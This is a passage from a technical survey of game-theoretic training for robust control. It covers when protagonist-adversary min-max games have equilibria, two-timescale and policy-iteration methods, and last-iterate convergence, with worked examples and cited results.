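A game has hidden convexity if it is nonconvex in the networks' weights but convex-concave in their outputs. For example, suppose the earlier policy, whose action is uvs for state s and weights u and v, has cost (uv − 1)². This cost is convex in the product uv but not in the two weights. At u = v = 0, both gradients are zero although the cost is 1, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. Everywhere else, a nonzero gradient in the product gives a nonzero gradient in the weights, so training can settle only where uv = 1, which is optimal.

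Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that wide networks can avoid such degenerate points. Let F and G be the outputs of the two players' networks. The cost must have the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear. Both networks have two layers, smooth activation functions and random Gaussian starting weights, and the players alternate their gradient steps. If the networks are wide enough, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the outputs never lose their sensitivity to them. Small gradients then guarantee that both players are close to their best responses. With high probability, the duality gap falls below ε after a number of steps that grows only as log(1/ε).

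The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide. Comparable results for training one network require the width to grow only in proportion to the number of examples.

A control task violates these assumptions in more basic ways. The theorem assumes a fixed set of inputs, but the states a robot's policies receive depend on what both players have done. The cost also lacks the required form, since it is not convex in the protagonist's gain K even in the linear-quadratic game, which involves no neural network. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention related work that applies hidden convexity to zero-sum Markov games with regularization, and that approach may be more promising for control.

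### A method that guarantees stationarity

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, drop the convex structure and aim only for a pair at which both gradients are close to zero. They measure how far the adversary is from stationarity by

G(x, y) = max over v of [ f(x, v) − (p/2)|v − y|² ] − f(x, y).

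G is the most the adversary could gain from a move after subtracting a penalty, weighted by p, for the distance moved. When p is large enough, the maximization is easy, and G is zero exactly where the adversary's gradient is zero. The method then updates both x and y to descend the single function f + ρG, with ρ fixed, so the players cannot cycle. It needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring both gradients below ε.

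However, G does not distinguish an adversary's best attack from its worst. If f is quadratic in y with curvature b and slope g, then G = g²/(2(p − b)), which is zero wherever g is zero, whether that point is a minimum or a maximum. In one of Dong and colleagues' own examples, a regression model x faces an adversary that chooses a label y between −5 and 5. Both gradients are zero at x = y = 0, where the loss is 0, although the adversary could raise it to 12.5.

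Their experiments have the same limitation. In a quadratic game with three variables, the adversary can raise the cost without limit, so there is no equilibrium. The new method reduced the gradients to 10⁻⁶ after 1,120 updates and 14,586 gradient evaluations, but it stopped at a point where the adversary could still raise the cost. Gradient descent-ascent diverged at all three pairs of learning rates tested, as the adversary kept raising the cost.

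The theorem assumes that the gradient of f changes at a bounded rate everywhere, that f + ρG is low only within a bounded region, and that near its stationary points the adversary's gradient responds to changes in y. The last assumption holds if the adversary's matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalues at those points. A neural adversary generally fails this condition, because different weights can produce the same policy. For example, doubling u and halving v in the uvs policy doesn't change its actions, so the adversary's objective has a flat direction. The first assumption fails in a control problem where the adversary can destabilize the system, as it can from K = −4.6, because the cost grows without bound at a finite gain.

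## Does an equilibrium in single, fixed policies always exist?

A training method can find an equilibrium only if the game has one. Matching pennies, in which each player has only two actions, has no equilibrium where each player sticks to one action. Such an equilibrium may also not exist when a protagonist and an adversary can each apply any force within a range, as a one-step game shows.

### A one-step game

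The protagonist chooses a control u and the adversary chooses a disturbance w, both between −1 and 1. The cost is

f(u, w) = (u + w)² − λw².

The protagonist is rewarded when the two forces cancel. The adversary is rewarded when they add up, but incurs a penalty of λw².

If λ is at least 1, the game has a saddle point at u = w = 0. The protagonist cannot gain by moving alone because f(u, 0) = u² is never negative, and the adversary cannot gain because f(0, w) = (1 − λ)w² is never positive.

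If λ is below 1, the penalty is too small to stop f from curving upwards in w, so for any fixed u the strongest attack is a full push in the same direction as u. The protagonist's loss is then (1 + |u|)² − λ, which is smallest at u = 0, so the min-max value is 1 − λ. If the adversary has to fix w first, the protagonist cancels it with u = −w and only the penalty remains. The adversary then does best with w = 0, so the max-min value is 0. The two values would be equal if a saddle point existed, so this game has no saddle point.

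Suppose λ = 0.5 and u starts slightly above zero. The adversary responds with w = 1, the protagonist with u = −1, the adversary with w = −1 and the protagonist with u = 1. From then on, both players flip between −1 and 1, and the cost is 3.5 after each of the adversary's moves and −0.5 after each of the protagonist's.

Small gradient steps hide the problem. With λ = 0.5, this is the game x² + 2xy + y²/2 from the previous section with limits on both variables, so gradient descent-ascent settles at the origin from nearby starting points. The run ends with the right protagonist, but its cost of 0 is misleading because a new adversary could raise it to 0.5.

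### Why only the adversary has to randomize

Now let the adversary choose w = 1 or w = −1 with equal odds. The protagonist's expected cost is

½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² − λ = u² + 1 − λ,

so its best response is u = 0. Against u = 0 the cost is (1 − λ)w², so the adversary can do no better than ±1. This is a mixed equilibrium, but only the adversary randomizes.

The protagonist doesn't need to randomize because f is convex in u. For any w, the average of f over several controls is at least the value of f at their average, so a protagonist that replaces a random control with its mean never does worse. When λ is below 1, f is also convex in w, but the adversary is maximizing f, so it would do worse by replacing its random push with the mean push, which is zero.

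The same argument covers every game in which the cost is continuous, each player's range of actions is bounded, closed and convex, and the cost is convex in the protagonist's action. The best deterministic protagonist then has the same worst-case cost as the best randomized one. An engineer can safely deploy a single controller, but may have to train it against several adversaries. In the one-step game, for example, training against w = 1 alone moves the protagonist to u = −1, where a push of w = −1 produces a cost of 4 − λ.

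### When the protagonist has to randomize

Convexity can also fail on the protagonist's side. Two models by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, show when this matters. In both, an adversary interferes with the protagonist's actions, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much:

- In the probabilistic model, the system carries out the protagonist's action a with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b with probability α. This resembles an occasional sudden shove.
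- In the noisy model, the system always carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αb. This resembles a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that the order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference even if both players use only deterministic policies. The expected reward in a state is (1 − α)r(a) + αr(b), and the next-state probabilities are weighted in the same way. Neither player's action changes which action is best for the other in that state, so neither gains from choosing actions at random.

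The noisy model has no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the blended action. With α = 0.1, if the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the blend is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the protagonist plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², where b is the adversary's action, which is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does. This mirrors the one-step game, because here the protagonist is the player who maximizes a convex function.

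RARL is closer to the noisy model because both players apply forces at the same time. Whether its protagonist needs to randomize depends on the task. A reward that falls off smoothly around a target posture favours a steady response, while a task with two good but incompatible responses, such as bracing left or right, may favour an unpredictable one.

Tessler and colleagues used deterministic neural policies for both models in their experiments, although they note that this is suboptimal for the noisy model. On the simulated hopper, the probabilistic model did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in the settings could radically change the noisy model's results. This difference fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because another prediction failed. In the probabilistic model, it should not matter which player gets more updates per round, but performance fell when the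 adversary got more. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the protagonist may have had too few updates.

### Unlimited disturbances

If w were unbounded in the one-step game, an adversary with λ below 1 could raise the cost without limit against any u, and randomizing would not help the protagonist.

The linear-quadratic game has the same kind of threshold, which we can find by hand for the one-variable system from the earlier sections. With K = −6, the protagonist cancels the current state completely, so the next state is −0.15w. A push of w therefore adds (1 + 36) × 0.0225w² = 0.8325w² to the protagonist's cost one step later, while the adversary's penalty is Rw w². If Rw is below 0.8325, the added cost exceeds the penalty for every push, and the adversary can increase the difference by pushing harder. No other gain lowers this threshold, because K = −6 has the lowest H-infinity norm. The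 earlier examples used Rw = 2.0736, which is well above it.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove a general version for systems with random noise and a disturbance that acts directly on every state variable. With a penalty of γ² per unit of squared disturbance, some controller has a finite worst-case cost if and only if the game's Riccati equation has a positive semidefinite solution P smaller than γ²I.

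In the one-variable system, the matching condition is 0.0225P < Rw. At Rw = 0.5, the Riccati equation still has a positive root, P = 41.1. But 0.0225 × 41.1 is 0.92, which exceeds Rw, so the root is not admissible and the true worst-case cost is infinite. The value of the game rises only from 33.97 to 37 as Rw falls from 2.0736 to 0.8325, so it is of little use in predicting this failure.

Even above the threshold, whether the policies form an equilibrium depends on which alternatives the players may consider. Zhang, Yang and Başar use an admissible Riccati solution to show that the game has a value, but to show that the equilibrium policies form a saddle point, they also need Q − L\*ᵀRwL\* to be positive definite. The one-variable system does not meet this condition. If the adversary keeps L\* = 0.8834 and the protagonist switches to K = 0, the state grows by a factor of 2.83 per step and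 each step costs −0.62x², so the total cost is minus infinity. The gain K\* is therefore a best response to L\* only among gains that keep the system stable. K\* is still robust, because no disturbance can raise its cost above 33.97x₀².

Random noise adds further exceptions. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, 2020) considers players who choose their actions for the whole run in advance. Finite upper and lower values guarantee a saddle point in deterministic games, but not in games with noise. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2014) allows the players' actions to change the size of the noise. A saddle point in feedback policies may then not exist even if the Riccati equation has a solution, because that solution may not be regular enough.

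### The Isaacs condition

Robots move in continuous time, which removes some of the conflict in the one-step game. Suppose the state starts at 0 and a step lasts Δ seconds. The players' forces move the state to Δ(u + w), and the adversary pays λΔw². The cost is then

Δ²(u + w)² − λΔw² = Δ²[(u + w)² − (λ/Δ)w²].

This is the original game with λ/Δ in place of λ, so it has a saddle point whenever Δ is at most λ. Even if λ is 0, the min-max and max-min values differ by only Δ². A run of fixed length has a number of steps proportional to 1/Δ, so the sum of these differences is proportional to Δ and vanishes as the steps get shorter.

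The general version of this idea is the Isaacs condition, from the theory of differential games, in which two players steer a system in continuous time. Let V(x) be the value of the game from state x. The Hamiltonian H is the current rate of cost plus the rate at which the players' actions change V. *Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control*, by its 2020 authors, gives the condition as

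min over u of max over w of H = max over w of min over u of H.

The condition must hold at every state. *Verification theorem related to a zero sum stochastic differential game* (2024) explains that the min-max and max-min values satisfy two different equations unless it does. When the condition holds, the two equations are the same, and the game has a value as long as that equation is well posed.

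Many mechanical systems meet the Isaacs condition. If both forces enter the dynamics linearly and the cost is quadratic in each, H is a sum of one term in u and another in w, as in the games of *Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control* (2023). The minimum and maximum can then be taken separately, so their order doesn't matter. Plaksin and Kalev (2024) prove in *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that under the Isaacs condition, a single function that scores the players' actions approximately solves both the min-max and the max-min version of the problem.

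The condition compares the players' options only at one moment, so it does not guarantee a finite value over a long run. Take the system dx/dt = u + w with cost rate x² + u² − λw² and no limits on the forces. It meets the Isaacs condition for every positive λ. If the value has the form Px², then P must satisfy

1 − P² + P²/λ = 0, so P = 1/√(1 − 1/λ).

This has a solution only if λ is above 1. With λ = 0.5, a run that lasts τ seconds and has no final cost has the value tan(τ)x², which becomes infinite at τ = π/2, about 1.57 seconds. Control theorists call this time a conjugate point, and Başar and Bernhard (2008) devote an appendix of their textbook on H-infinity control to how conjugate points relate to the existence of a value. For infinitely long runs, *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore assumes stabilizability and bounded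 data as well as the Isaacs condition.

If the cost rate is (u + w)² − λw² with λ below 1, the Isaacs condition fails at every moment. Shorter time steps do not help, but randomizing does. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (2015) cites proofs by Buckdahn, Li, Quincampoix and others that games without this condition have a value if the players use suitable mixed strategies.

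### What randomizing guarantees

Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has a mixed equilibrium if each player's set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for a range of forces) and the payoffs are continuous. Randomizing removes the need for the payoff to be convex or concave in the players' actions, because the expected payoff is always linear in each player's probabilities. The one-step game meets these conditions for every λ, but the game with unlimited disturbances does not, because its action sets are unbounded.

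Payoffs in robotics can be discontinuous, for example when a slightly harder push makes a foot slip. Dasgupta and Maskin showed in 1986 that mixed equilibria still exist in many games with discontinuous payoffs. Roughly, the jumps must be confined to a thin set of action pairs, and a player at a jump must be able to do almost as well by changing its action slightly in one direction. A simulated robot with many contacts may not satisfy these conditions.

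Shapley's classical theorem of 1953 guarantees an equilibrium in zero-sum games with many steps and finitely many states and actions. It applies when later rewards are discounted or, as in the version that Daskalakis and colleagues use, when every step has some chance of ending the game. At the equilibrium, each player draws its action afresh at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

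The proof starts with a guess for the value of each state. The guess defines a one-step game in every state, whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving these games with mixed strategies gives an improved guess. With a discount factor γ < 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single set of values. The mixed strategies that solve the one-step games at these values form the equilibrium.

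Tessler and colleagues extend the argument to compact sets of continuous actions, provided that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions and the number of states is still finite. For example, if the one-step game is repeated with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the guesses starting from 0 are 0.5, 0.95, 1.355 and so on, approaching 5.

### Random actions or random policies

A player can also randomize by drawing one deterministic policy before the run and following it throughout. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, call this a mixture of policies. A mixture takes far more numbers to describe than a policy that randomizes at each step. With 10 states and 3 actions, the mixture needs a probability for each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, while the other policy needs 30 probabilities.

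The two can perform very differently against an adversary with memory. If the robot plays ten rounds of the bracing game and keeps to a side it picked at random before the first, the adversary sees the choice in round one and wins the other nine, so the robot's expected total is −9. If the robot picks a side at random each round, its expected total is 0. An adversary without memory could not exploit the first approach, so testing against one would miss the weakness.

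Policy-gradient methods usually randomize the action at each step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for distributions over whole sets of network weights, partly because an equilibrium between two single networks might not exist. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium between such distributions if the weights are limited to a closed, bounded range and the expected return varies continuously with them.

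### What a restricted family of policies does

Shapley's theorem applies when a player can set its action probabilities in each state separately. A network cannot do this, because its weights affect its behaviour in many states. Bowling and Veloso study whether equilibria still exist when players can use only some of their policies.

If the restricted family contains an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, it remains an equilibrium under the restriction, because a player with fewer alternatives has no new way to gain by deviating. The linear-quadratic game therefore still has an equilibrium when the players use only linear gains. However, *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* reports that optimal disturbance attenuation can require nonlinear control even when the system is linear.

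If the family excludes every unrestricted equilibrium, the restricted game may have no equilibrium. In games with a single state and finitely many actions, one still exists if the family is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its policies. Bowling and Veloso show that convexity is not enough when there are several states. In their zero-sum counterexample, one player's first action largely decides which of two matrix games comes next, and both players must use the same action probabilities in every state. Whatever the opponent does, the first player's best responses are all deterministic, because a blend suits neither matrix game. But none of the four pairs of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, so the restricted game has none.

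A discounted game always has an equilibrium if each player can adjust its probabilities in each state independently of the other states, within a convex set for that state. Networks with shared weights generally don't meet this condition.

The shape of a network's output distribution can also rule out an equilibrium. In the one-step game, the adversary needs a distribution with peaks at −1 and 1, but a standard continuous-control policy draws its action from a single bell curve. Suppose the adversary draws w from a normal distribution with a mean m between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation σ of at most 0.5. The expected cost is

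(u + m)² − λm² + (1 − λ)σ².

For λ below 1, the adversary always sets σ to 0.5, which leaves the original game in u and m, and that game has no saddle point. The adversary is now random, but its mean m still flips between −1 and 1 as the players best-respond to each other. If the simulator clips forces to the allowed range and σ has no upper limit, the adversary can get close to the equilibrium with a very large σ, because clipping then turns almost every draw into −1 or 1.

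Bowling and Veloso point out that players who learn best responses can converge only to an equilibrium, so they cannot converge if the restricted game has none. A policy with the best worst case may still exist. In the one-step game, that policy is u = 0, and the protagonist can find it by minimizing the cost after the adversary has responded, (1 + |u|)² − λ, instead of the cost against any one adversary.

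## Does it help if one player learns much faster than the other?

An adversary that learns much faster than the protagonist stays close to its best response, so the protagonist's slow steps lower the worst-case cost

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

where x and y are the players' parameters and the protagonist minimizes f. Updates at such unequal speeds are known as two-timescale updates.

In the bracing game, f = xy with x and y between −1 and 1, so Φ(x) = |x|. If the adversary learns τ times as fast as the protagonist and the steps are small, then

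dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = τx,

and τx² + y² stays constant while y is inside its limits. Because y cannot exceed 1, x ends up within 1/√τ of zero. At τ = 100 the robot's worst-case loss is eventually at most 0.1, although its strategy keeps moving. The adversary can still swing all the way between −1 and 1.

### When both players use policy iteration

Policy iteration, a classical single-player method, computes the value of the current policy in every state, then switches to the actions that look best given those values. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, Condon's result on cycling also covers two opponents who both use policy iteration, but the players converge if one uses policy iteration and the other computes a best response every round.

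A game with a single state illustrates the difference. In each round the protagonist plays 1 or 2 and the adversary plays A or B. The protagonist pays a cost, and the game then continues or stops at random:

| | Protagonist plays 1 | Protagonist plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays A | cost 3, continues with probability 3/4 | cost 6, continues with probability 1/4 |
| Adversary plays B | cost 2, continues with probability 3/4 | cost 1, continues with probability 3/4 |

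If the players never change their actions, the expected total is the cost divided by the probability of stopping. This gives 12 for A1, 8 for A2, 8 for B1 and 4 for B2.

Naive policy iteration takes the current pair's total as the cost of continuing, then moves both players to the equilibrium of the resulting one-round game. Starting from A1, the cost of continuing is 12, and the four pairs cost 12 (A1), 9 (A2), 11 (B1) and 10 (B2). The equilibrium is B2. B2's total is 4, which changes the costs to 6, 7, 5 and 4, in the same order. The equilibrium is now A1, so the players alternate between A1 and B2 forever.

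If we instead evaluate the protagonist's action against the adversary's best response, action 1 has a worst case of 12, so the protagonist switches to action 2 as before. Action 2 has a worst case of 8, against A. With 8 as the cost of continuing, the equilibrium is A2, so the protagonist stays with action 2 and the process stops at the equilibrium of the full game.

In *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022) report a similar oscillation, between values of −12 and −4, and classify RARL as one of the naive methods. When the adversary plays a best response in every evaluation, the protagonist's worst-case performance never declines from one round to the next.

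The convergent method, which Hoffman and Karp published in 1966, can take a lot of computation. According to Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, it can require solving on the order of 1/(1 − α) complete single-player problems, where α is the discount factor, or about 100 when α = 0.99. Winnicki and Srikant repair the naive method with less computation by having the players look several rounds ahead before they change policies. In the example, three rounds are enough. Solving the one-round game three times, using each result as the next cost of continuing, leads to A2 from either point of the cycle.

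### Independent policy gradient in Markov games

Daskalakis and colleagues replace the best-responding player with one that takes larger gradient steps than its opponent. Their Markov games have finitely many states and actions, and each step ends the game with probability at least ζ. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not the opponent's actions. It uses REINFORCE to directly update its action probabilities in each state, and it sometimes acts at random to keep exploring.

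The expected cost V(x, y) is not convex in x, so slow descent might seem likely to stop at a false equilibrium. Gradient dominance rules this out. For the protagonist, it takes the form

V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y) ≤ C [ (1/ζ) · max over x′ of ⟨∇ₓV, x − x′⟩ + 2εₓ/ζ³ ],

where εₓ is the probability of a random exploratory action. The left-hand side is what the protagonist could gain by switching to a best response. The inner product estimates, from the gradient alone, what it could gain by moving towards x′. If no such move helps, the protagonist is already at a best response, up to an error caused by exploration. The adversary satisfies a matching inequality.

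The factor C depends on how well the starting states cover the states a player visits when best-responding. For each state, the relevant ratio is its share of those visits divided by its share of starts. If a state accounts for 20% of visits but only 1% of runs start there, the ratio is 20. The minimax mismatch coefficient is the largest such ratio over all states and opposing policies, using the most favourable best response where there are several. With a coefficient of 20 and ζ = 0.1, the possible gain could be 200 times the gradient's estimate. If a best response visits a state where no run starts, as may happen with a robot that always starts upright, the coefficient can be infinite, and the guarantee then puts no limit on the possible gain.

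To bring the protagonist within ε of the best worst-case cost, the theorem uses a protagonist learning rate of order ε^10.5 and an adversary learning rate of order ε^6. For ε = 0.1, these are about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors, so the adversary learns about 30,000 times as fast. The number of runs is polynomial in 1/ε, the mismatch coefficient, 1/ζ and the numbers of states and actions. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these rates, which are far too small to use in practice.

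The proof treats the protagonist as descending Φ. This function can have kinks, like |x| at zero, so the proof works with a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

Φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [ Φ(x′) + |x − x′|²/(2λ) ].

For Φ(x) = |x| without limits on x, Φ_λ replaces the kink with the parabola x²/(2λ) when |x| is at most λ. If the adversary always played an exact best response, standard results would show that the slope of Φ_λ becomes small. The new step is to show that a fast adversary is, on average, close enough to a best response for the slope to still become small. Gradient dominance then implies that the worst-case cost is nearly optimal.

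The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the run:

expected average of Φ(xᵢ) over all rounds i ≤ min Φ + ε.

A protagonist drawn at random from the run has an expected excess cost of at most ε, but the final one might perform badly. A guarantee for the adversary requires a second run with the roles reversed.

The players also have to agree in advance which of them will learn more slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues consider this a limitation because the players are then not fully independent. The limitation matters little in robust training, where one engineer sets both learning rates.

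### Fast adversaries and false equilibria

With neural networks, gradient dominance can fail and training can again settle at false equilibria. Near a stationary point of a game with one variable per player, a speed ratio of τ changes the earlier equations to

dx/dt = −ax − cy and dy/dt = τ(cx + by).

The point is stable if τb < a and c² > ab. Two examples from the discussion of false equilibria respond to τ in opposite ways:

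- In x² + 2xy + y²/2, a = 2 and b = 1. The origin, where the adversary is stuck at its weakest attack, is stable for τ below 2 and unstable above it.
- In −x² + 2xy − y²/2, a = −2 and b = −1. The origin, a local minimax point, is unstable for τ below 2 and stable above it.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) generalizes this to any number of variables. Apart from degenerate cases, a stationary point is stable at all learning-rate ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other stationary point that is stable at equal rates becomes unstable above some finite ratio. In one of the paper's games, a false equilibrium at the origin attracts the players at equal rates but not above a ratio of 2. The game also has a local Nash equilibrium elsewhere, which is stable at every ratio.

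Computing these thresholds requires the second derivatives at the stationary point, which an engineer doesn't know before training. The theorem also excludes points where the adversary's objective has a flat direction, and a neural adversary's objective usually has one.

Removing a false equilibrium doesn't ensure that the players settle elsewhere. The game xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), which Hsieh and colleagues used to produce an attracting cycle, has no stable stationary point at any ratio of learning rates. A fast adversary still limits the protagonist's worst-case cost. For ε = 0.1 and a very large τ, |x| stays below about 0.04 on the cycle, so this cost stays below 0.07, compared with up to 2.2 at equal rates.

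### Gradient dominance alone does not stop cycling

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is a form of gradient dominance that uses the squared gradient:

f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ C |∇ₓf(x, y)|².

For a single player, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition guarantees that gradient descent reaches a minimum at a linear rate. The two-sided PŁ condition requires the corresponding inequality for the adversary too, and every stationary point is then a true equilibrium. These properties suggest that plain gradient descent-ascent may converge.

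Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a counterexample with one variable per player. Near the equilibrium the function is

f(x, y) = (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², with γ ≈ 0.253,

so nearby players spiral inwards. Farther out, Mourrat bends the function until the flow conserves a quantity similar to x² + y² in the bilinear game. Players who start there circle the equilibrium forever. A second version cycles even though f is strongly convex in x.

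The PŁ condition describes how each player would learn against a fixed opponent, but it does not limit how strongly the players' updates affect each other. When f is strongly convex-strongly concave, the players' combined motion always brings them closer to equilibrium. The PŁ condition does not guarantee this, though Mourrat proves that the players do converge when they are close to the equilibrium. The proofs cover continuous time, but Mourrat expects the cycles to persist in discrete steps.

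This also means that any proof that plain descent-ascent converges in linear-quadratic games, which is an open problem, will need to use more of the game's structure than gradient dominance for each player. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, find oscillations even when the players choose probability distributions with entropy regularization. In both settings, earlier proofs show that modified dynamics converge when one player learns fast enough relative to the other.

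### How much faster is fast enough?

A rough calculation gives the answer when only the adversary satisfies a PŁ condition. Let μ be the strength of that condition, ℓ the largest rate at which the gradients change, and κ = ℓ/μ. Suppose the adversary learns ρ times as fast as the protagonist, and let time run on the adversary's learning timescale.

The protagonist then moves at speed |∇Φ|/ρ, and the adversary's best response moves up to κ times as fast. The adversary closes its distance to the best response at a rate of about μ, so it lags by about κ|∇Φ|/(ρμ). This lag changes the protagonist's gradient by up to ℓ times the size of the lag, or about κ²|∇Φ|/ρ. This maximum error is smaller than |∇Φ| only if ρ is above κ².

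Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves that a general guarantee requires a ratio of order κ². For any fixed ratio below a constant times κ², there is a game in which the players fall into a cycle, even with exact gradients. The worst-case loss in this game is a simple quadratic bowl, which the protagonist could easily descend on its own. But the adversary's lag keeps turning the protagonist's steps sideways, so it circles the bottom without getting close.

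Ratios far above κ² also cause problems, since the protagonist's steps become so small that training time grows in proportion to the ratio. At the best fixed ratio, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient of Φ below ε is of order

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and the formula leaves out factors that do not depend on κ, σ or ε. The noise term is large because random errors in the adversary's steps push the protagonist off course, and the slow protagonist takes a long time to recover.

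Smoothed alternating descent-ascent, which keeps the protagonist close to a slowly moving average of its past positions, reduces the growth in the number of steps to κ with exact gradients and κ² when noise dominates. For κ = 100, that means about 100 times fewer steps in the first case and 10,000 times fewer in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ha's lower bound assumes that the ratio between the players' learning rates is fixed and that the rates never increase, so other schedules might do better.

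### Learning at equal speeds from payoffs alone

The speeds can also differ inside each player instead of between the players. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, give both players the same rule and let each see only its own payoffs. In a game with one state, a player keeps an estimate q(a) of what each action earns. After playing action a and receiving reward r, it updates

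q(a) ← q(a) + α(r − q(a)),

and it moves its policy a small step towards a smoothed best response:

π ← π + β(softmax(q/T) − π).

The softmax gives higher probability to actions with higher estimates, and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. Because β is much smaller than α, the estimates keep up with the opponent's slowly changing policy. In games with several states, an outer loop also updates the value of each state.

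The 2023 analysis gives a sample bound of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but the smoothing leaves an error. In a one-state game with m actions, this error can be as large as 2T log m. Lowering T reduces the error but makes some actions extremely rare. With two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, an error bound of 0.05 requires T ≈ 0.036, where the guaranteed minimum probability of an action is about 10⁻²⁴. If T is lowered enough to keep the smoothing error within ε, the sample bound grows exponentially in 1/ε.

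A later paper, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024), solves this by mixing in some uniformly random actions. It then takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples, up to logarithmic factors, for the expected duality gap of the current policies to fall below ε. For ε = 0.1, this is 100 million samples before constants. Unlike the two-timescale guarantee, this one covers both players and their final policies. But the theorem for games with several states requires the players to keep visiting every state under every pair of deterministic policies. A robot that can learn never to fall violates this assumption, because it then stops visiting the fallen states.

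### Which player should be fast?

The adversary should learn faster than the protagonist if the goal is a robust protagonist. If the speeds in the bracing game were reversed, the adversary would stay near its equilibrium while the robot swung between −1 and 1, with a worst-case loss of up to 1. A fast protagonist can also stabilize a false equilibrium. In x² + 2xy + y²/2, the weak attack at the origin is stable whenever the adversary learns less than twice as fast as the protagonist, which includes every case where the protagonist is faster.

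In the linear-quadratic game, either player can be the slower learner, but the protagonist stays robust throughout training only if it is the slower one. In games without a saddle point, the protagonist has to be the slower learner. A slower adversary learns to move first and have the protagonist respond, but in deployment the protagonist has to commit to its policy first.

The main drawback of having the adversary learn much faster is that it takes more data. Each protagonist update must follow many adversary updates, so with a fixed amount of data the protagonist may learn too little. Tessler and colleagues suspected this was why extra adversary updates lowered performance in their experiments.

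Ren and colleagues approximate a fully trained adversary without waiting for one. If the adversary plays action i with probability wᵢ and the resulting cost is cᵢ, they evaluate the protagonist by

(1/ρ) log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(ρcᵢ),

where ρ is now a smoothing parameter. This lies between the average cost and the worst cost, and approaches the worst as ρ grows. Suppose one attack costs 1, another costs 0, and the adversary uses the damaging one only 10% of the time. The average cost is 0.1, but with ρ = 10 the formula gives 0.77. If the adversary uses the damaging attack only once in 100,000 times, the formula gives 0.02, so the protagonist would get almost no warning of it.

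## Can the current policies converge, and not only their average?

The two-timescale guarantee applies to a protagonist picked at random from the whole training run, but RARL keeps the last one. In convex-concave games, small changes to gradient descent-ascent make the last iterate converge. In Markov games, this has so far required larger changes to the algorithm.

### Using a later gradient

Extragradient, which Korpelevich analysed in 1976, computes two gradients per step. On f = xy, the players first take a trial step:

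x̃ = x − ηy and ỹ = y + ηx.

They then go back to where they were and move by the gradients found at the trial point:

x′ = x − ηỹ = (1 − η²)x − ηy,

y′ = y + ηx̃ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²),

so the distance to equilibrium shrinks for every η between 0 and 1. The trial point lies a little further round the circle, and the tangent there, seen from the old position, points slightly inwards.

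Optimistic updates predict the later gradient instead of computing it, on the assumption that it will change by as much as it did in the previous step. On f = xy they become

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁) and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

If we write the position as a complex number z = x + iy, this becomes zₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2iη)zₜ − iηzₜ₋₁. Its solutions are combinations of two spirals, each of which multiplies z by a fixed number r per step, where r² − (1 + 2iη)r + iη = 0. For η below 1/2,

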